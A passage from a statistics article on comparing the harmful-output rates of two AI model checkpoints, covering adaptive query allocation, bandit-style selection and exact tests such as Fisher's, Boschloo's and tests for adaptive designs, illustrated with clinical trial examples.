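r(r/x)^γ / [ r(r/x)^γ + (1 − r)((1 − r)/(1 − x))^γ ]

The rule is doubly adaptive because it responds both to the outcomes, through r, and to the allocation so far, through x. The constant γ sets how strongly the rule corrects an allocation that is off target. With γ = 0, the evaluator sends the next query to A with probability r, whatever the allocation so far. With γ = 2 and a target share of 58% for A, A gets the next query with probability 72% if it has had 50% of the queries so far, and 43% if it has had 65%.

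The final share still varies from one experiment to the next, mostly because the estimated rates do. For 2% against 1% with γ = 2, Zhang's large-sample variance formula gives a standard deviation for A's share of about 3.5 percentage points after 4,600 queries and 7.5 points after 1,000. The target is only 8 points from an equal split. By a rough calculation, this variation cancels a sixth of the 3% Neyman saving at 4,600 queries and four fifths of it at 1,000.

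A different rule makes A's share of the queries vary somewhat less. Hu, Zhang and He (2009), in *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs*, replaced the smooth formula with one that depends only on whether A is above or below its target share, r. If A is above it, the next query goes to A with probability αr; if A is below it, with probability 1 − α(1 − r). For a target of 58% and α = 1/2, those probabilities are 29% and 79%. In large samples no rule with the same target can have a smaller variance. When Hu and colleagues simulated trials of 100 patients with success rates of 90% and 70%, aiming at the play-the-winner split, the standard deviation of the share was about 8 points, compared with 9.5 for the doubly adaptive biased coin. The rule makes allocations easier to predict. Zhang's new family of designs avoids this while keeping the smaller variance, but that refinement matters little when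 a script draws the prompts.

Rare harm causes a worse problem at the start. After 100 queries, a checkpoint with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of having given no harmful answers. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the Neyman formula assigns every further query to the other checkpoint. Pin and colleagues had this problem in their simulations of CALISTO. Neyman allocation based on the true rates would give the drug to 29% of patients, but after a burn-in of only two patients per arm, the simulated trials gave it to 13% on average.

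One simple fix, used by Hu and colleagues, is to add half a success to the count and one patient to the total, so 100 harmless answers in a row give an estimated harmful-output rate of 0.5% instead of zero. Another, suggested by Rosenberger and colleagues, is to allocate equally until each arm has had both successes and failures. In trials of 50 patients, Pin and colleagues found that the second fix removed most of the difference in results between adaptive and equal allocation. If both checkpoints rarely fail, it would also keep allocation equal for much of the test.

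### Picking the safer checkpoint with a fixed budget

So far the aim has been to keep the variance small. An evaluator may care more about not naming the wrong checkpoint as safer, and the best split of queries for that aim is different.

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2011), in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?*, challenged the widespread belief that the allocation that minimizes variance also maximizes power. The usual argument uses a normal curve to approximate the chance of missing a difference. When the true difference is fixed and the trial is large, that chance is tiny, smaller than the error in the approximation.

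They also worked out the best split under two different assumptions. In the first, the gap between the rates shrinks as the trial grows, so that the test stays difficult. The two standard deviations then converge, and an equal split is optimal. In the second, the rates stay fixed and the chance of a miss falls exponentially as the trial grows. The best split then depends on the rates, but it is usually much closer to equal than the Neyman split. For success rates of 85% and 95%, it is 54/46, compared with a Neyman split of 62/38.

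Machine-learning researchers reached the same mathematics from another direction. In their terms, each checkpoint is an arm of a two-armed bandit, a name taken from slot machines. The evaluator has a fixed budget of n queries, may use all past results to choose the next arm, and must name the better arm at the end. If A gets a fixed share w of the queries, the probability of naming the wrong one shrinks roughly like e^(−gn) for large n, where

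g = −ln[ (1 − p_A)^w (1 − p_B)^(1−w) + p_A^w p_B^(1−w) ]

A larger g means fewer queries for the same risk of a wrong choice. At 2% against 1% with an equal split, g is 0.00087, so every 800 further queries roughly halve that risk. Maximising g over w gives these splits:

| p_A | p_B | Best split for picking the safer one | Saving over an equal split | Neyman split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 53/47 | 0.3% | 58/42 |
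| 5% | 1% | 56/44 | 1.6% | 69/31 |
| 10% | 1% | 59/41 | 3.1% | 75/25 |

By this measure, the Neyman split needs about 1%, 5% and 11% more queries than an equal split in the three cases. This is because a wrong choice happens when the two estimates meet somewhere between the true rates. Near a common rate, the two standard deviations are similar, so a strong skew towards A leaves B's estimate too noisy. Exact power calculations can also reverse Neyman's recommendation when the budget is finite, as real budgets are.

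Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) proved in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* that, for normally distributed outcomes with known standard deviations, no strategy, adaptive or not, can improve on Neyman allocation in the large-budget limit. An equal split does as well only when the standard deviations are equal. When they differ, it needs a larger budget, but at most twice as large, the same bound as before.

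For yes-or-no outcomes, Kaufmann and colleagues proved that no strategy that eventually finds the right answer for every pair of rates can have a larger g than the best fixed split. But choosing the best fixed split requires knowing the rates. The equal split does nearly as well, and they call it "advisable in practice". They left open whether a single adaptive strategy could match the best fixed split for every pair of rates.

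Degenne proved in 2023 that none can. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, then proved a stronger result. If a strategy does at least as well as equal sampling for every pair of unequal rates, measured by g, then it does exactly as well for every pair. Any strategy that beats equal sampling for one pair of rates must therefore do worse for some other pair.

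In their proof, Wang and colleagues first show that a strategy that never does worse than equal sampling must split the queries about equally when the two rates are nearly the same. If it favoured one checkpoint there, it would do worse than equal sampling at some other pair of rates. Next, suppose A is the less safe checkpoint and the strategy wrongly picks it as the safer one. The data must then have looked as though the rates were nearly equal, with A slightly safer. The strategy splits the queries about equally on such data, so its risk of a wrong choice can't shrink faster than that of equal sampling.

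The theorem concerns how fast the risk falls as the budget grows without limit, so it does not rule out gains at a particular budget, such as 2,000 queries. It also compares strategies over all pairs of rates, so an evaluator with good reason to expect rates of 10% and 1% can still choose a 59/41 split and do better if that guess is right. A bandit strategy always names a winner, whereas an evaluator needs the option of declaring no difference. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because Azriel and colleagues derived the same g for the chance that a test with a fixed threshold misses a difference.

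An equal split is the sensible default for two checkpoints because an unequal split could gain only 0.3% in the most common kind of comparison. An equal split also lets the evaluator send every prompt to both checkpoints, which can save far more.

With three or more checkpoints, it is less clear whether equal sampling is best. Wang and colleagues did not find an adaptive strategy that beats it for every set of success rates. They showed that Successive Rejects, a well-known strategy that drops the worst arm after each phase, does slightly worse than equal sampling when the success rates are 50%, 30% and 30%. They conjecture that equal sampling is also optimal for two arms with several other kinds of outcome, but have not proved it.

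Bandit methods are nevertheless popular for choosing among many language models, where testing everything is expensive. According to *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026), one leaderboard spent roughly $40,000 comparing nine models across nine benchmarks. The paper's method, like the standard one it builds on, tests promising models more and weak ones less. With two fairly safe checkpoints, it would send more queries to the safer one, the opposite of Neyman allocation. This approach makes sense for the paper's 2,200 models, because a few queries are enough to rule out most of them. With only two checkpoints, neglecting the weaker one makes the estimated difference between them less precise.

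## Exact tests when the split is fixed in advance

Suppose the evaluator has chosen a split, equal or not, and has kept to it whatever the answers looked like. The sample-size formula for an equal split assumes the Wald test, which divides the observed gap by its estimated standard error:

z = (p̂_A − p̂_B) / √( p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)/n_B )

Here p̂_A and p̂_B are the observed harmful-output rates. The cut-off of 1.96 comes from treating z as a draw from a normal curve.

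This is unreliable when there are few harmful answers. Counts of two or three do not follow a normal curve, and the standard error is estimated from those same counts. The worst case is again a checkpoint with no harmful answers, because its estimated standard deviation is zero.

With an equal split, the Wald test inflates the false positive rate only modestly. Pin and colleagues simulated trials with 25 patients per arm and the same success rate in both arms, where a 5% test should give 5% false positives. The Wald test gave between 4.8% and 6.4%, with 6.4% at a success rate of 50% and 5.0% at a success rate of 10%.

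An uneven split can be much worse. Suppose A gets 800 queries, B gets 200, and both have a true rate of 0.5%. B then has a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers, and A has a 57% chance of giving at least four. Whenever both happen, z exceeds 1.96, so the evaluator falsely declares B safer about 21% of the time. The error rate in that direction should be 2.5%. A split this uneven is realistic, since the Neyman formula gave 81/19 for OpenAI's prompt-injection rates.

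The score test fixes this problem by pooling the two checkpoints' results to estimate the standard error. With four harmful answers from A and none from B, z falls from 2.0 to 1.0. But Pin and colleagues found that the score test had a false-positive rate of 6.4% at a common rate of one half. An exact test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the stated level at every common rate.

### The unknown common rate

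In one example, each checkpoint receives ten queries, and A gives four harmful answers while B gives none. How surprising would this result be if the two checkpoints had equal rates of harmful answers?

The probability of exactly this table depends on the common rate, p. It is 210 p⁴(1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 0.9% if p is 20% but only 1 in 41,000 if p is 2%. The null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal, but it doesn't specify their value. Statisticians call p a nuisance parameter because the evaluator needs it for the calculation but only wants to know about the difference between the rates.

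### Fisher's test

R. A. Fisher's solution was to treat the total number of harmful answers as given. If A gives a harmful answers and B gives b, the probability of the table is

C(n_A, a) × C(n_B, b) × p^(a+b) × (1 − p)^(n−a−b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability of the total, a + b, is C(n, a + b) times the same powers of p and 1 − p. Dividing the first by the second makes p disappear:

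P(table given the total) = C(n_A, a) × C(n_B, b) / C(n, a + b)

In the example there are four harmful answers among 20, and C(20, 4) = 4,845 equally likely ways to place them.

| Harmful from A | Harmful from B | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 210 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 24.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 2,025 | 41.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,200 | 24.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 210 | 4.3% |

No table with this total is more favourable to B than the observed one, so Fisher's one-sided p-value is 210/4,845, or 0.043.

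The test keeps the rate of false claims within the permitted level, but it is stricter than it needs to be. A two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% in each direction. With ten queries per checkpoint and four harmful answers in total, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 4.3%, so the evaluator can't declare a difference and that part of the permitted error goes unused. The same happens to some degree at every other total. As a result, the chance of falsely declaring B safer at a nominal 2.5% never exceeds 0.64%, whatever harmful-answer rate the two checkpoints share.

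More queries do not fix this if harm is rare. With 500 queries each, if the two checkpoints are equally harmful, each harmful answer is about equally likely to come from A or B. If B gives no harmful answers, the p-value is below 0.025 only when A gives at least six, since five give 0.031 and six give 0.015. For the hypothetical table with ten harmful answers from one checkpoint and five from the other, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.149, compared with 0.10 from the large-sample calculation.

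### Barnard's worst case

Barnard (1945), in *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables*, lets the total vary and considers every value of the common rate p from 0 to 1. The evaluator ranks all possible tables by how strongly they favour B. For each p, the evaluator then sums the probabilities of the tables ranked at least as high as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these sums, so it is at least as large as the sum at the true common rate.

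The result depends heavily on how the evaluator ranks the tables. If the ranking uses the gap between the observed rates, every table in which A has at least four more harmful answers than B counts as at least as extreme as the observed one. The worst-case p-value for the example is then 0.058, which is higher than Fisher's.

In *Significance Tests for 2X2 Tables* (1947), Barnard ranked tables using three criteria: convexity, symmetry and the largest possible rejection region. Convexity means that if a table counts against A, so does any table with one more harmful answer from A or one fewer from B. The procedure, which took a lot of work in 1947, starts from the most extreme table and keeps adding whichever permitted table gives the lowest worst-case p-value, as Fay and Hunsberger (2019) explain in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*.

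### Boschloo's test

Boschloo (1970), in *Raised conditional level of significance for the 2 × 2‐table*, used a much simpler ranking, by Fisher's p-value. The evaluator computes this p-value for every possible table, selects the tables whose p-value is no higher than the observed table's, and finds their worst-case total probability.

In the example, 23 of the 121 possible tables have a Fisher p-value of 210/4,845 or less. At a common rate of one half, all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of 20 labels are equally likely, so the sum is a matter of counting:

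| Harmful from B | Harmful from A | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 10 | 848 |
| 1 | 6 to 10 | 3,860 |
| 2 | 7 to 10 | 7,920 |
| 3 | 8 to 10 | 6,720 |
| 4 | 9 or 10 | 2,310 |
| 5 | 10 | 252 |
| 6 | 10 | 210 |
| Total | | 22,120 |

Dividing 22,120 by 1,048,576 gives 0.0211, or about 2.1%. Every other common rate gives a smaller probability, such as 1.5% at a rate of 20% and 0.06% at 5%, so Boschloo's p-value is 0.021. An evaluator who allows a 2.5% chance of a false claim in each direction can therefore declare B safer using Boschloo's test, but not using Fisher's.

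Readers can check this with the function boschloo_exact in the Python library SciPy. If the first column holds A's harmful and harmless counts, the second holds B's, and the alternative is set to "greater", the function should return a statistic of 0.0433, which is Fisher's p-value, and a Boschloo p-value of 0.0211.

Here are the one-sided p-values for the same table under each method:

| Method | p-value | Guaranteed error rate |
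|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.005 | No |
| Score | 0.013 | No |
| Boschloo | 0.021 | Yes |
| Fisher | 0.043 | Yes |
| Worst case, ranked by the gap in rates | 0.058 | Yes |

### Why Boschloo's test never has less power than Fisher's

Suppose Fisher's p-value for the observed table is t. By construction, if the rates are equal, the probability of a Fisher p-value of t or less is at most t given any total. The average of these probabilities over the totals is therefore also at most t, whatever the common rate. Boschloo's p-value is the largest such average over all common rates, so it is at most t. An evaluator who can declare a difference with Fisher's test can therefore also declare one with Boschloo's, so Boschloo's test has at least as much power for every pair of rates.

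Boschloo described the method as Fisher's test with a raised threshold, and reported that the threshold can often be doubled in smaller samples. With ten queries each, the evaluator can declare B safer at any Fisher p-value up to 0.043 instead of 0.025. This adds six tables to the 17 that Fisher's test allows. Adding the tables with the next-lowest p-values, such as five harmful answers from A and one from B, would raise the worst-case error rate to about 3.1%, which occurs when both checkpoints give harmful answers roughly 30% of the time.

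Six tables can make a large difference to a test's power. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2025) reports that with ten patients per arm and success rates of 1% and 51%, Fisher's test has 60.3% power and Boschloo's has 80.1%. If we read these as harmful-output rates, with A at 51%, nearly all of the gain comes from the table in the example, four harmful answers against none, which occurs 17.8% of the time.

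Most checkpoint comparisons involve rates far from those. With 150 queries per checkpoint and rates of 1% and 7%, the power is 70.3% for Fisher's test and 75.6% for Boschloo's. The gap narrows slowly as the number of harmful answers grows. For rates of 2% and 1%, by a standard approximation, Fisher's test needs about 200 more queries per checkpoint than the 2,300 given by the large-sample formula. Avoiding even half of those 400 extra queries across the two checkpoints would save more than Neyman allocation does.

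### Should the total be treated as fixed?

Fisher's test fits experiments in which both totals are fixed in advance. In a famous example, Muriel Bristol tasted eight cups of tea, knowing that four had the milk in first, and had to pick out those four. An evaluator comparing checkpoints fixes the number of queries to each, but not the number of harmful answers. SciPy's tutorial *Fisher's exact test* notes that the test is conservative in such cases.

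Fisher objected to this in 1945. As Baas and colleagues describe it in their paper on adaptive trials, he argued that a p-value should not draw on hypothetical experiments that were much more or less informative than the real one. In the worked example, only 210 of the 22,120 sequences behind Boschloo's p-value have four harmful answers in total. The other 99% have more, and the calculation assumes a common rate of one half, which is hard to reconcile with the observed four harmful answers out of 20. It does seem odd that these sequences should determine how strong the evidence is.

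The total also gives very little information about which checkpoint is safer. Fay and Hunsberger cite Chernoff's calculation that conditioning on the total loses little information unless the two rates are far apart. In 1984 Frank Yates defended conditioning on these grounds, and argued that the case for unconditional tests relied too heavily on fixed significance levels. He wanted researchers to report p-values instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Most of the discussants agreed, including Barnard, who had long since given up his own test.

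But an evaluator who must decide whether to declare a checkpoint safer has a good reply to Yates. The decision needs a threshold to limit how often such declarations are false over many evaluations, and those evaluations will have different totals. Boschloo's test keeps to that limit and misses fewer real differences than Fisher's. Its p-value is a poorer measure of the evidence in a single table, but the decision doesn't require a good measure of that.

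How the prompts were chosen also matters. Baas and colleagues suggest that an unconditional test is reasonable when the participants are a random sample of those eligible, and a conditional one may be more natural when a trial includes most of them, as with a rare disease. Queries drawn at random from a large pool are like the first case, so Boschloo's test suits them better. An evaluator who divides a whole suite of 400 prompts at random between A and B is closer to the second. If both checkpoints would give the same answer to each prompt, the total is the same however the prompts fall, and Fisher's test fits exactly. (If every prompt goes to both checkpoints, the answers are paired and call for McNemar's test instead.)

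Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to make it before seeing the results. Reporting the smaller of the two p-values amounts to reporting Boschloo's, which is never larger, but doing the same with several unconditional tests would break the guarantee.

### Testing in both directions

Fisher's test has more than one two-sided version. The common software default adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one, which can produce strange results when the split is uneven. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of 7 events out of 262 in one group and 30 out of 494 in the other. The two-sided p-value for equal odds is 0.04996, so the test narrowly rejects equal odds at the 5% level, but the same method does not reject an odds ratio of 0.99 or 1.01.

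They recommend running two one-sided tests at 2.5% each, so that the evaluator also learns which checkpoint is safer. For the ten-against-ten table, doubling the one-sided p-values gives 0.087 with Fisher's test and 0.042 with Boschloo's.

An extra query can also reduce the power of an exact test. With four queries per checkpoint and 2.5% in each direction, Fisher's test allows a declaration only if one checkpoint fails every time and the other never does. Adding a fifth query to the safer checkpoint leaves that requirement in place but gives the checkpoint one more chance to fail. The effect is slight in large tests, but it is worth computing the exact power for a few nearby budgets before choosing one.

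### Letting a computer choose the tables

The worst case often falls at a common rate that the data have ruled out. In 1994, Berger and Boos proposed searching only within a confidence interval for the common rate and adding the interval's error probability, γ, to the p-value. With 15 harmful answers in 1,000 queries and γ = 0.001, the search would cover only rates from roughly 0.5% to 3.2%. In the ten-against-ten example, the restriction would not help, because the interval still includes the worst case at one half, and adding γ would raise the p-value from 0.021 to 0.022.

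Baas, Racah and colleagues drop the ranking and choose the tables that lead to a declaration by solving a knapsack problem. A table's value is its contribution to power, averaged over all pairs of rates in which the new treatment is better. Its weight is its contribution to the type I error rate, and the total weight must stay within 2.5% at every rate the two treatments could share. The program checks this limit on a grid of rates and uses a bound to cover the rates in between. It also enforces Barnard's convexity condition.

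The knapsack test often has much more power than Fisher's test, with a gain of up to 35 percentage points in one comparison with arms of 4 and 16. Its gain over good unconditional tests is usually small. With ten per arm, it has exactly the same power as Boschloo's test. With 150 per arm and rates of 1% and 7%, its power is 80.5%, compared with 75.6% for Boschloo's.

The paper also re-analyses a Merck trial with numbers much like those of a checkpoint comparison. A rash developed in 8 of 148 patients in one group and 1 of 132 in the other. The one-sided p-value is 0.027 with Fisher's test and 0.013 with the knapsack test, so only the knapsack test finds a significant difference at the 2.5% level. The choice of test may affect the results of many other trials, since Fisher's test accounts for about 25–30% of the two-group analyses of binary or categorical data in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry.

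Computing time is the main obstacle to using the knapsack test for red-teaming. The test takes roughly two hours for 300 participants, and the 2% against 1% comparison needs about 4,600 queries. For larger samples, the paper recommends the Berger and Boos versions of two other unconditional tests. If slightly too many false positives would be tolerable, it suggests Fisher's mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed table. In the worked example the mid-p-value is 0.022, very close to Boschloo's figure, but it doesn't guarantee that the false positive rate stays within the chosen limit.

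## Exact tests when the split depends on the results

Tests designed for a fixed split no longer guarantee their stated false-positive rate when earlier results decide which checkpoint gets the next query. Pin and colleagues simulated 50-patient trials in which an adaptive rule aimed for the Neyman split after a burn-in of two patients per arm. Both treatments had a success rate of 20%, so every significant result was a false positive. A Wald test at the 5% level gave false positives in 82.2% of the trials.

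### How the false positives arise

Neyman allocation and the Wald test treat successes and failures alike, so the same thing would happen with two checkpoints that both give harmful answers 20% of the time. Suppose that after the burn-in A has given two harmless answers, and B one harmless and one harmful. A's estimated standard deviation is zero, so the Neyman formula assigns all 46 remaining queries to B. If 10 of B's 48 answers are harmful, B's observed rate is 21% and A's is still 0 out of 2. The Wald test treats A's rate as known exactly and gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. That makes z about 3.6, and the evaluator declares A safer after seeing only two of its answers.

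This kind of lock-in is hard to avoid with a short burn-in. If both checkpoints have a rate of 20%, there is a 90% chance that at least one checkpoint's two burn-in answers get the same label.

Pin and colleagues tried several remedies in trials of the same size:

| Method | False positives at a common rate of 10% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, burn-in of 2 per arm | 68.2% | 82.2% | 61.9% |
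| Neyman, burn-in of 6 per arm | 51.7% | 45.3% | 11.1% |
| Neyman, burn-in of 15 per arm | 19.0% | 12.2% | 6.9% |
| Neyman, equal allocation while either variance estimate is zero | 4.8% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Neyman, one artificial success and failure added to each arm | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Equal allocation | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |

None of them keeps the error rate within 5% throughout. The corrected estimator in the fifth row comes closest, but its error rate is between 6.4% and 7.1% for all common rates from 30% to 70%.

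A larger trial can have a higher error rate. With a burn-in of six per arm and a common rate of 10%, the error rate rises from 51.7% with 50 patients to 76.5% with 200. The neglected arm still has only about six patients, while the extra patients make the other arm's estimate look more and more precise. In the simulations of CALISTO, with 1,502 patients and a burn-in of two per arm, the error rate was 95.9%. The same problem can also arise when comparing fairly safe checkpoints, because at a harmful-output rate of 1%, a checkpoint needs about 300 queries to have a 95% chance of giving even one harmful answer.

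Smoother allocation rules help, but they don't lower the error rate enough. When Baas, Pin and colleagues used the doubly adaptive biased coin with a burn-in of six patients per arm, the Wald test's error rate still reached about 15% when the rate shared by both arms was near 0 or 1. This happened with both 50 and 250 patients.

The score test would not have found a significant difference in the example above, because pooling the results raises the standard error to 29 points and lowers z to 0.7. Pin and colleagues nevertheless report that it fails under Neyman allocation, with an error rate of 3.1% when both success rates are 20% and 80.2% when both are 80%. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes neither the allocation rule nor the test, so the two error rates should be equal, and at least one of them looks wrong.

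### A four-query example

An experiment with four queries shows what a correct test has to take into account. The evaluator sends the first query to A and the second to B. Each of the other two queries goes to whichever checkpoint has the lower observed harmful-output rate, and a coin toss settles ties. At the end, A has had one query and B three, and exactly one of the four answers was harmful. If the checkpoints are equally safe, how likely is it that the harmful answer came from A?

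Had the evaluator fixed the split in advance, each of the four answers would be equally likely to be the harmful one, and the probability would be 1/4. Under the adaptive rule it is 4/5:

- If A's only answer was harmful, B looks safer from then on, and the rule is certain to send both remaining queries to B.
- If the harmful answer came from B, it must have been B's last, because an earlier one would have sent the next query to A. The checkpoints were therefore tied before the third query and again before the fourth, and the coin had to favour B both times. The probability of that is 1/4.

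The first history is four times as likely as the second, so its probability is 4/5 given that one of the two occurred. A split of one to three is already a sign that A failed early. Fisher's test ignores this because it assumes the evaluator chose the split in advance.

### Path coefficients

Suppose A gives h_A harmful answers in n_A queries, and B gives h_B in n_B. Under an adaptive rule, the probability of this table is

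g × p_A^(h_A) × (1 − p_A)^(n_A − h_A) × p_B^(h_B) × (1 − p_B)^(n_B − h_B)

The number g is the path coefficient, and it contains everything that depends on the allocation rule. Each order of queries and labels that ends in this table contributes the product of the probabilities with which the rule made its choices, and g is the sum of these products. With a fixed split, g is C(n_A, h_A) × C(n_B, h_B), as in Fisher's calculation. In the four-query example, g is 1 if the harmful answer came from A and 1/4 if it came from B.

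Listing every order is hopeless for a realistic budget, but there is no need to. The last answer came from A or B and was harmful or harmless, so a table after t queries can have come from at most four tables after t − 1. The coefficients therefore follow from one another:

g of a table = the sum, over those earlier tables, of g × the probability that the rule then chose the checkpoint in question

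The final table in which A has one harmful answer in two queries and B has none in two can be reached in two ways. The first is from A with 1 in 2 and B with 0 in 1. That table has g = 1/2, and the rule always sends the last query to B, so it contributes 1/2. The second is from A with 0 in 1 and B with 0 in 2. That table also has g = 1/2, but the checkpoints are tied, so a coin toss sends the last query to A with probability 1/2, and the contribution is 1/4. The total is 3/4.

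According to Baas, Jacko and Villar, Wei and colleagues proposed exact tests of this kind in 1990 for trials of at most 20 patients, and Yi's 2013 calculations handled up to 85. The program by Baas and colleagues handles up to 960. It computes g separately from the two harmful-output rates, because g does not depend on them. The evaluator therefore runs the recursion only once, and can then find the error rate or power at any pair of rates by multiplying and adding.

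### Tests that condition on the total

If the two rates are equal, every answer is harmful with the same probability p, whichever checkpoint gave it. The total number of harmful answers, s, then follows the ordinary binomial distribution however the rule behaves. Dividing by its probability removes p, just as in Fisher's test:

P(table given the total) = g / C(n, s)

These are the possible results of the four-query experiment when one answer is harmful:

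| A: harmful / queries | B: harmful / queries | g | Probability given the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 3/4 | 18.75% |
| 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 1/4 | 6.25% |
| 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1/4 | 6.25% |
| 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3/4 | 18.75% |
| 0 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 25% |

If the evaluator ranks tables by the gap between the observed rates, the first row is the most favourable to B, and its one-sided p-value is 0.25. The second row has a p-value of 0.25 + 0.1875 ≈ 0.44. Fisher's test happens to give the same p-value for the first row, but it gives 0.50 for the second. Four queries with one harmful answer cannot support any claim, but the calculation is the same for a real budget, with a longer table.

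Wei and colleagues conditioned on the final split as well as the total. Begg supported this in 1990, on the same grounds that Fisher had objected to unconditional tests. Fleming replied that conditioning on the split might throw away information about the treatments, and suggested conditioning on the total alone.

The example supports Fleming. Given one failure in total and a split of one to three, the first row has a p-value of 4/5, although no result could be more favourable to B. The third row, in which A failed once in three queries and B passed its only one, is a weaker result but has a smaller p-value, 1/5. By fixing the split, the evaluator discards the information in the rule's response to A's early failure.

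### The unconditional test and a generalised Boschloo test

The unconditional test again takes the worst case over the common rate p, but the ranking now includes tables with other splits as well as other totals. In the example, the first row's table has a larger gap than any other reachable table, so the p-value is the maximum probability of that table alone. Its probability is p(1 − p)³, which is highest at p = 1/4, so the p-value is 0.105.

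A computer cannot try every value of p, so Baas, Jacko and Villar check a grid of values and bound how steeply the error rate can rise between neighbouring points. They space the points closely enough to allow for that rise. For trials of size 960, they saved time by checking only whole percentages, which leaves a small gap in the proof.

Baas, Pin and colleagues carried Boschloo's idea over to adaptive designs. They rank the tables by the p-value given the total instead of by Fisher's, and then raise the threshold in the same way. With an equal split fixed in advance, the total and the gap determine the whole table, and the result is a test of Boschloo's type. A one-sided version gives 0.109 for the first row of the example:

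| Test | One-sided p-value when A fails 1 in 1 and B fails 0 in 3 |
|---|---|
| Fisher, ignoring the rule | 0.25 |
| Given the total | 0.25 |
| Given the total and the split | 0.80 |
| Unconditional, ranked by the gap | 0.105 |
| Generalised Boschloo | 0.109 |

They also prove that if the allocation rule is symmetric, the generalised Boschloo test declares a difference whenever the test given the total does. A rule is symmetric if swapping the names A and B leaves every path coefficient unchanged, as in the example. A rule that starts by favouring A because the evaluator expects A to be worse is not symmetric.

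The lemma needs symmetry because the test given the total allows 2.5% for each direction separately, while the Boschloo version ranks tables by the size of the difference in either direction. The two tests agree only if the directions mirror each other. An evaluator who raises the threshold for each one-sided test separately does not need symmetry, because the argument that Boschloo's test is never less powerful than Fisher's then applies unchanged.

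### How much of the permitted error each test uses

Baas, Jacko and Villar computed error rates for a rule called randomised dynamic programming. It plans ahead to get as many successes as it can, but never gives either arm more than a 90% chance of the next patient. Translated into harmful-output rates, with harmless answers as successes, these are their results for 960 queries and two-sided tests at 5%:

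| Common harmful-output rate | Given the total | Given the total and the split | Unconditional | Wald, cut-off of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.97% | 1.52% | 0.64% | 1.40% |
| 5% | 4.98% | 2.59% | 2.26% | 3.74% |
| 30% | 4.99% | 3.52% | 3.94% | 5.67% |
| 90% | 4.98% | 3.08% | 5.00% | 6.53% |

The unconditional test uses a single cut-off, whatever rate of harmful answers the two checkpoints share. The Wald statistic is least reliable when nearly every answer is harmful, so the cut-off has to rise to 2.10. As a result, when only 1% of answers are harmful, the test's actual error rate is about an eighth of the allowed rate. The conditional test has a separate cut-off for each total, which keeps its error rate close to the allowed rate at every shared rate of harmful answers. With a fixed equal split, by contrast, the conditional test is usually the more cautious of the two.

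Fisher's test, applied as if the evaluator had fixed the split, had a false-positive rate above 5% when harm was rare. Keeping it within 5% whatever harm rate the groups shared required lowering the test's p-value threshold to 4.4% for 240 patients and 4.3% for 960.

When neither arm ever fails, the test given the total still finds a difference in 4.61% of trials of 960 patients, which is absurd. The Wald statistic in that study includes one artificial success and one artificial failure per arm, so the arm with more patients gets the better adjusted rate. These false positives occur in the trials with the most lopsided splits, which arise by chance. The error rate stays within the 5% limit, but getting more queries is not evidence that a checkpoint is safer when neither checkpoint gave a harmful answer. The later study by Baas, Pin and colleagues avoids the problem by setting the statistic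 to zero when the observed rates are equal.

### Batches, delays and planned stops

The recursion works whenever the current table contains everything the allocation rule uses. If the rule uses more than the four counts, the evaluator adds the missing information to the table.

The easiest case is when the evaluator sends queries in batches, say 100 at a time, and updates the split after each batch. The recursion then takes one step per batch. If k of the 100 go to A, each step also counts the ways to place the new harmful answers among A's k queries and B's 100 − k.

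Delays require more computation. If each label arrives d queries late, the table must also record which checkpoint received each of the last d queries, because their results are still pending. This multiplies the number of tables by up to 2^d, or 1,024 for a delay of ten queries. An evaluator with slow human judges would do better to wait for a whole batch of labels.

If the experiment can stop at planned looks, the evaluator writes down in advance when to look at the results and which results end the experiment. In the calculation, a table that meets the stopping condition stays unchanged in all later steps, and the error rate is the total probability of a false declaration across all looks. The calculation does not cover stopping without such a plan.

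### Two trials re-analysed

The ARREST trial combined batches with planned stops. Its designers set the stopping threshold of 0.986 by simulating only a 12% survival rate. Baas, Jacko and Villar calculated the error rate at every common survival rate. It passes 5% as soon as the common rate exceeds 12%, and peaks at about 8%. The 12% assumption matters because 7 of the 29 patients (24%) in the final comparison survived.

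A threshold of about 0.992 would have kept the error within 5% at every rate. The trial stopped at 0.9861, so under the exact threshold it would have continued to a second group of patients. Baas and colleagues also built a version that conditions on the total. They divided the 5% equally among ten one-sided tests, two at each of the five looks, which made this version more cautious than the unconditional one at the early looks.

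The other trial, by Reiertsen and colleagues in 1993, compared two drugs for preventing blood clots in 327 patients having digestive surgery. It used play-the-winner with an extra rule that switched treatments after 15 consecutive patients on the same one. Outcomes took a week, so the trialists ran several sequences side by side. The success rates were 83.0% on enoxaparin and 74.8% on dextran-70. A test from survival analysis compared the lengths of the runs on each drug and gave a p-value of 0.05.

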